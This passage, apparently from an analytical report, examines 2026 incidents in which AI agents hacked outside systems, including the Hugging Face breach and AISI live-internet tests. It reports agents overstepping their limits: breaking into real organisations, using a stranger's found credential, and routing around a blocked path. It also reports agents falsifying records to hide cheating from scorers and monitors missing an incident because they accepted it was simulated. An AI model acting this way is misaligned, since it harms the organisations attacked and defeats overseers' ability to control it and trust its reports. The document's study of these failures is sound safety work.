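None of those audits had included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. OpenAI's agents had also misbehaved mostly on tasks they could not complete as intended. These cases support adding impossible tasks to standard test suites more strongly than adding any other condition, and such tasks are easy to create. Anthropic has since added one to its pre-release tests.

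While collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set from runs with internet access that the July search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other case as severe. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently.

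### AISI's runs on the live internet

In July the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately tested agents with live internet access and filters switched off, so the test depended on the model's own judgement of what it was allowed to do. The institute found 19 unsanctioned actions across ten of 122 runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies the model as Mythos 5.

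The 19 actions came from only ten runs, so they can't be treated as 19 independent events. Counting runs instead gives a rate of about 8 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 4 to 15 per cent. This is the best estimate of a rate from the 2026 cases, because AISI knew how many runs had internet access and examined a defined set of them. It applies only to that model, those tasks and that set-up.

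The three organisations' figures look wildly inconsistent until one considers what each of them counted.

| Source of the figure | Group counted | Event counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 122 runs, all with internet access | Any unsanctioned action | 8% |
| Anthropic, July | 141,006 runs that could have had internet access | Unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems | 0.004% |
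| METR, on OpenAI's agents | 533 agents already on the message board | Joining the attack on Hugging Face | Over 90% |

The highest figure is about 20,000 times the lowest, but most of that difference could come from which group of runs each figure counts. Anthropic's July account does not give the number of runs in which the connection was open. If it had been open in only 100 of the 141,006 runs, the six with a break-in would be 6 per cent of those, close to AISI's figure. Forecasting the rate of misconduct after a safeguard fails requires the number of failures, which a developer cannot easily count if it did not know that a connection was open.

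### Were these just failures of basic security?

Some security specialists see the Hugging Face breach mainly as a failure of ordinary security. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to missed warnings and to gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. Much evidence supports this view. Many of OpenAI's agents shared one set of credentials, their package store was connected to the internet, and staff let a suspicious run continue. Anthropic's models got into real systems by basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

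This objection explains how the agents were able to do harm. Better security would lower *p*, the probability in the risk formula that safeguards fail. The formula's other unknown, the harm that follows a failure, depends partly on what the agents choose to do, because an open connection lets a model reach a stranger's computer but does not make the model attack it.

There is also direct evidence that the agents' conduct made a difference. OpenAI blocked one route through its package store in early July, and within days the agents found another through a flaw the company did not know about. In Anthropic's simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, different models faced the same openings and took harmful actions at very different rates. OpenAI's production harness and system prompt could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior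 that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded its breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

The most serious break-ins all came from tests in which testers had told agents to hack, so it may be unsurprising that they did. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use, when nobody has asked them to carry out a cyberattack. But at OpenAI in May, some agents took the first steps towards a break-in while doing ordinary work. The agent that first attacked the package store was filling in a spreadsheet. Another needed the missing protein database and looked for it with a stranger's Hugging Face credential that it had found on the internet.

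### Gaps in the record

METR's account of the Hugging Face breach is the most detailed available, but OpenAI set its scope and could remove non-public information. OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. The agreed questions did not include the ones most useful for predicting the next failure: how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

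The investigators had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on AI agents to read most of them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR did not catch Sol lying but is not confident that it would have noticed if Sol had lied. Three people could not have done the same amount of work in six days without AI, so they would have had to do a much smaller analysis.

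The transcripts are not entirely reliable. The agents wanted to hide their cheating from the scorer, and they falsified records in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. All the falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests. METR saw very little sign that agents were trying to deceive human reviewers, though it could not rule out subtler tampering.

Nobody knows how far the attack would have gone without interruption. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that METR's analysis identified as the main coordinators. METR does not know why they stopped. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. The amount of damage therefore depended both on the agents' intentions and abilities and on an interruption that had no known connection with any safeguard.

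After 13 July, a later group of agents rediscovered the message board and copied some of the first group's conventions. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material left over from the earlier attack and used it to regain administrator control of the package store. Tests that start every agent afresh would miss this reuse of what earlier agents left behind.

The known cases are only those that somebody noticed. OpenAI found the breach through an alarm set off when agents attacked its own systems, separately from the attack on Hugging Face. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's July account had detected nothing before Anthropic contacted them, and it had not yet managed to reach the third. Break-ins by agents that are more careful or do less damage are less likely to be recorded, and a developer that never searches its transcripts will have no incidents to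 report.

Automated searches can introduce their own bias. Anthropic tested new monitors that flag sabotage and extreme recklessness in a model's written reasoning. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the one that worries Anthropic most, but they caught the others. The monitor missed it because, like the model, it accepted the argument that everything was simulated.
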